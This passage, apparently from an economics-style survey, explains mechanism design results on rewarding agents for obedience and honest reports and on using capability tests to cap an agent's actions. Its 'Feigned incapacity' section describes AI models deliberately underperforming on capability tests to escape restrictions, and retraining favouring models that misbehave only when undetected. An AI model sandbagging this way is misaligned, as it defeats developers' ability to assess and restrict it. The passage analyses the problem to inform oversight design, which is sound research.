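Bergemann and colleagues also determine what an agent can be induced to do when its rewards depend on its report and its action but not on the state of the world. Such rewards can secure obedience in some cases but not others. Suppose a client wants deep foundations if the ground is soft and shallow ones if it is firm, and only the contractor will learn which it is. If digging deep costs the contractor 2 extra on soft ground and 4 extra on firm ground, a bonus of 3 for deep foundations makes the contractor dig deep only on soft ground. But firm ground may be easier to dig, because the sides of the trench hold up. If digging deep costs 4 extra on soft ground and 2 extra on firm ground, any bonus large enough to make the contractor dig deep on soft ground will do the same on firm ground.

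The general condition concerns loops of signals. Let aₖ be the action that the plan prescribes after signal sₖ, and let U(a, s) be the agent's expected payoff from action a after signal s, before any reward. Some rewards make the agent obey if and only if every loop of signals s₁, …, s_K, ending back at s₁, satisfies

Σₖ [U(aₖ, sₖ) − U(aₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0.

Passing the prescribed actions around the loop must not raise the agent's total payoff. For the foundations, this means that the extra cost of digging deep must be at least as high on firm ground as on soft ground.

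Honesty requires a similar condition on loops of types in which each type can pass for the next. Over each loop, the types' total payoff from their own reward schedules must be at least the total they would get if each took the next type's schedule and then acted as it pleased. The condition covers double deviations because it lets each type choose its action after misreporting.

Because agents cannot fake abilities, the honesty condition is often easy to meet. If the types form a strict ranking by capability, there are no loops to check, since a less capable type can never pass for a more capable one. The designer can then get honest reports by giving larger rewards to agents that prove more. This would be expensive with human contractors, but in the model rewards cost the designer nothing. Bergemann and colleagues have in mind the rewards used in training an AI system, which a developer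 can raise without spending money.

### Feigned incapacity

Developers often cannot adjust rewards precisely when they deploy a system, and decide only what to permit. Several leading AI companies have policies that tie deployment to capability test results. This gives a model an incentive to score badly if a low score would bring it more freedom. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge. They add that a model need not plan this, because repeated retraining can favour models that misbehave only when it goes undetected.

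In their example, an agent chooses a number, its action. The right number, the state, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The principal loses the square of the gap between the action and the state. The agent wants its action to exceed the state by b, its bias, and loses the square of the gap between its action and that target. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. The principal knows how bias varies with capability but doesn't know c. She tests the agent and then caps its actions.

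On a scale from 0 to 10, a principal who knew the agent's bias, b, would set the cap at 10 − b. The cap binds whenever the state is above the cap minus b, so it binds for states from 10 − 2b to 10. With squared losses, the best single action for a range of equally likely states is the midpoint, which here is 10 − b.

Suppose half of all agents can go up to 8 and half can go up to 10.

| Bias of agents that can reach 8 and 10 | Best limits if she knows the type | Average loss if she knows the type | If she tests the agent | With one cap for all |
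|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6 and 9 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.68 |
| 1 and 4 | 8 and 6 | 4.23 | 4.68 | 4.68 |

When the more capable agents are less biased, they earn a looser cap by showing in a test what they can do. The less capable agents would like that cap too, but they cannot pass the test, so the principal does as well as if she knew each agent's type. When the more capable agents are more biased, she would like to restrict them more, but they would pretend to be less capable to get the looser cap. The test therefore doesn't help her, and the best she can do is set a single cap of about 7.1.

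Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best rule gives agents in the middle a common cap and relaxes it for those that prove to be extremely capable. Like the flat stretch in Gan and Li's rules for hidden technologies, the common cap is meant to remove the gain from hiding.

### What the result owes to its assumptions

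Assuming squared losses and equally likely states makes the cap easy to calculate, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on these assumptions. It would hold for other loss functions as long as the principal's best cap is tighter when the agent is more biased and each further loosening of the cap helps the principal less than the last.

The assumption that capability determines bias matters more, because a capability test would not distinguish between two equally capable agents with different biases. The agents also differ in only one kind of ability and always err upwards, so a cap on their actions is a natural remedy. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that caps are not always the best way to restrict actions, although they come close in simulations.

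The finding that tests are useless also assumes that the principal can offer only permissions. If she could charge an agent with bias b 2b per unit of action, it would choose the right action whenever it could reach it. In the second row of the table, she would charge 2 per unit to agents that prove they can reach only 8, and 8 per unit to those that prove they can reach 10. The more capable agents would prefer the lower charge, but a bonus of 39 for proving their capability is enough to make them honest. Her average loss would fall from 4.68 to 0.13. This would require rewards that cost her nothing and an agent that responds to them as the model assumes.

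Finally, the principal has to know in advance whether more capable agents are more or less biased, and she can't learn this from a capability test. If she believes that the first row of the table applies, she sets caps of 6 and 9. If the second row actually applies, the more capable agents have a bias of 4 but still get the looser cap. Her average loss is then 6.42, slightly more than the 6.37 she would lose by setting no caps.
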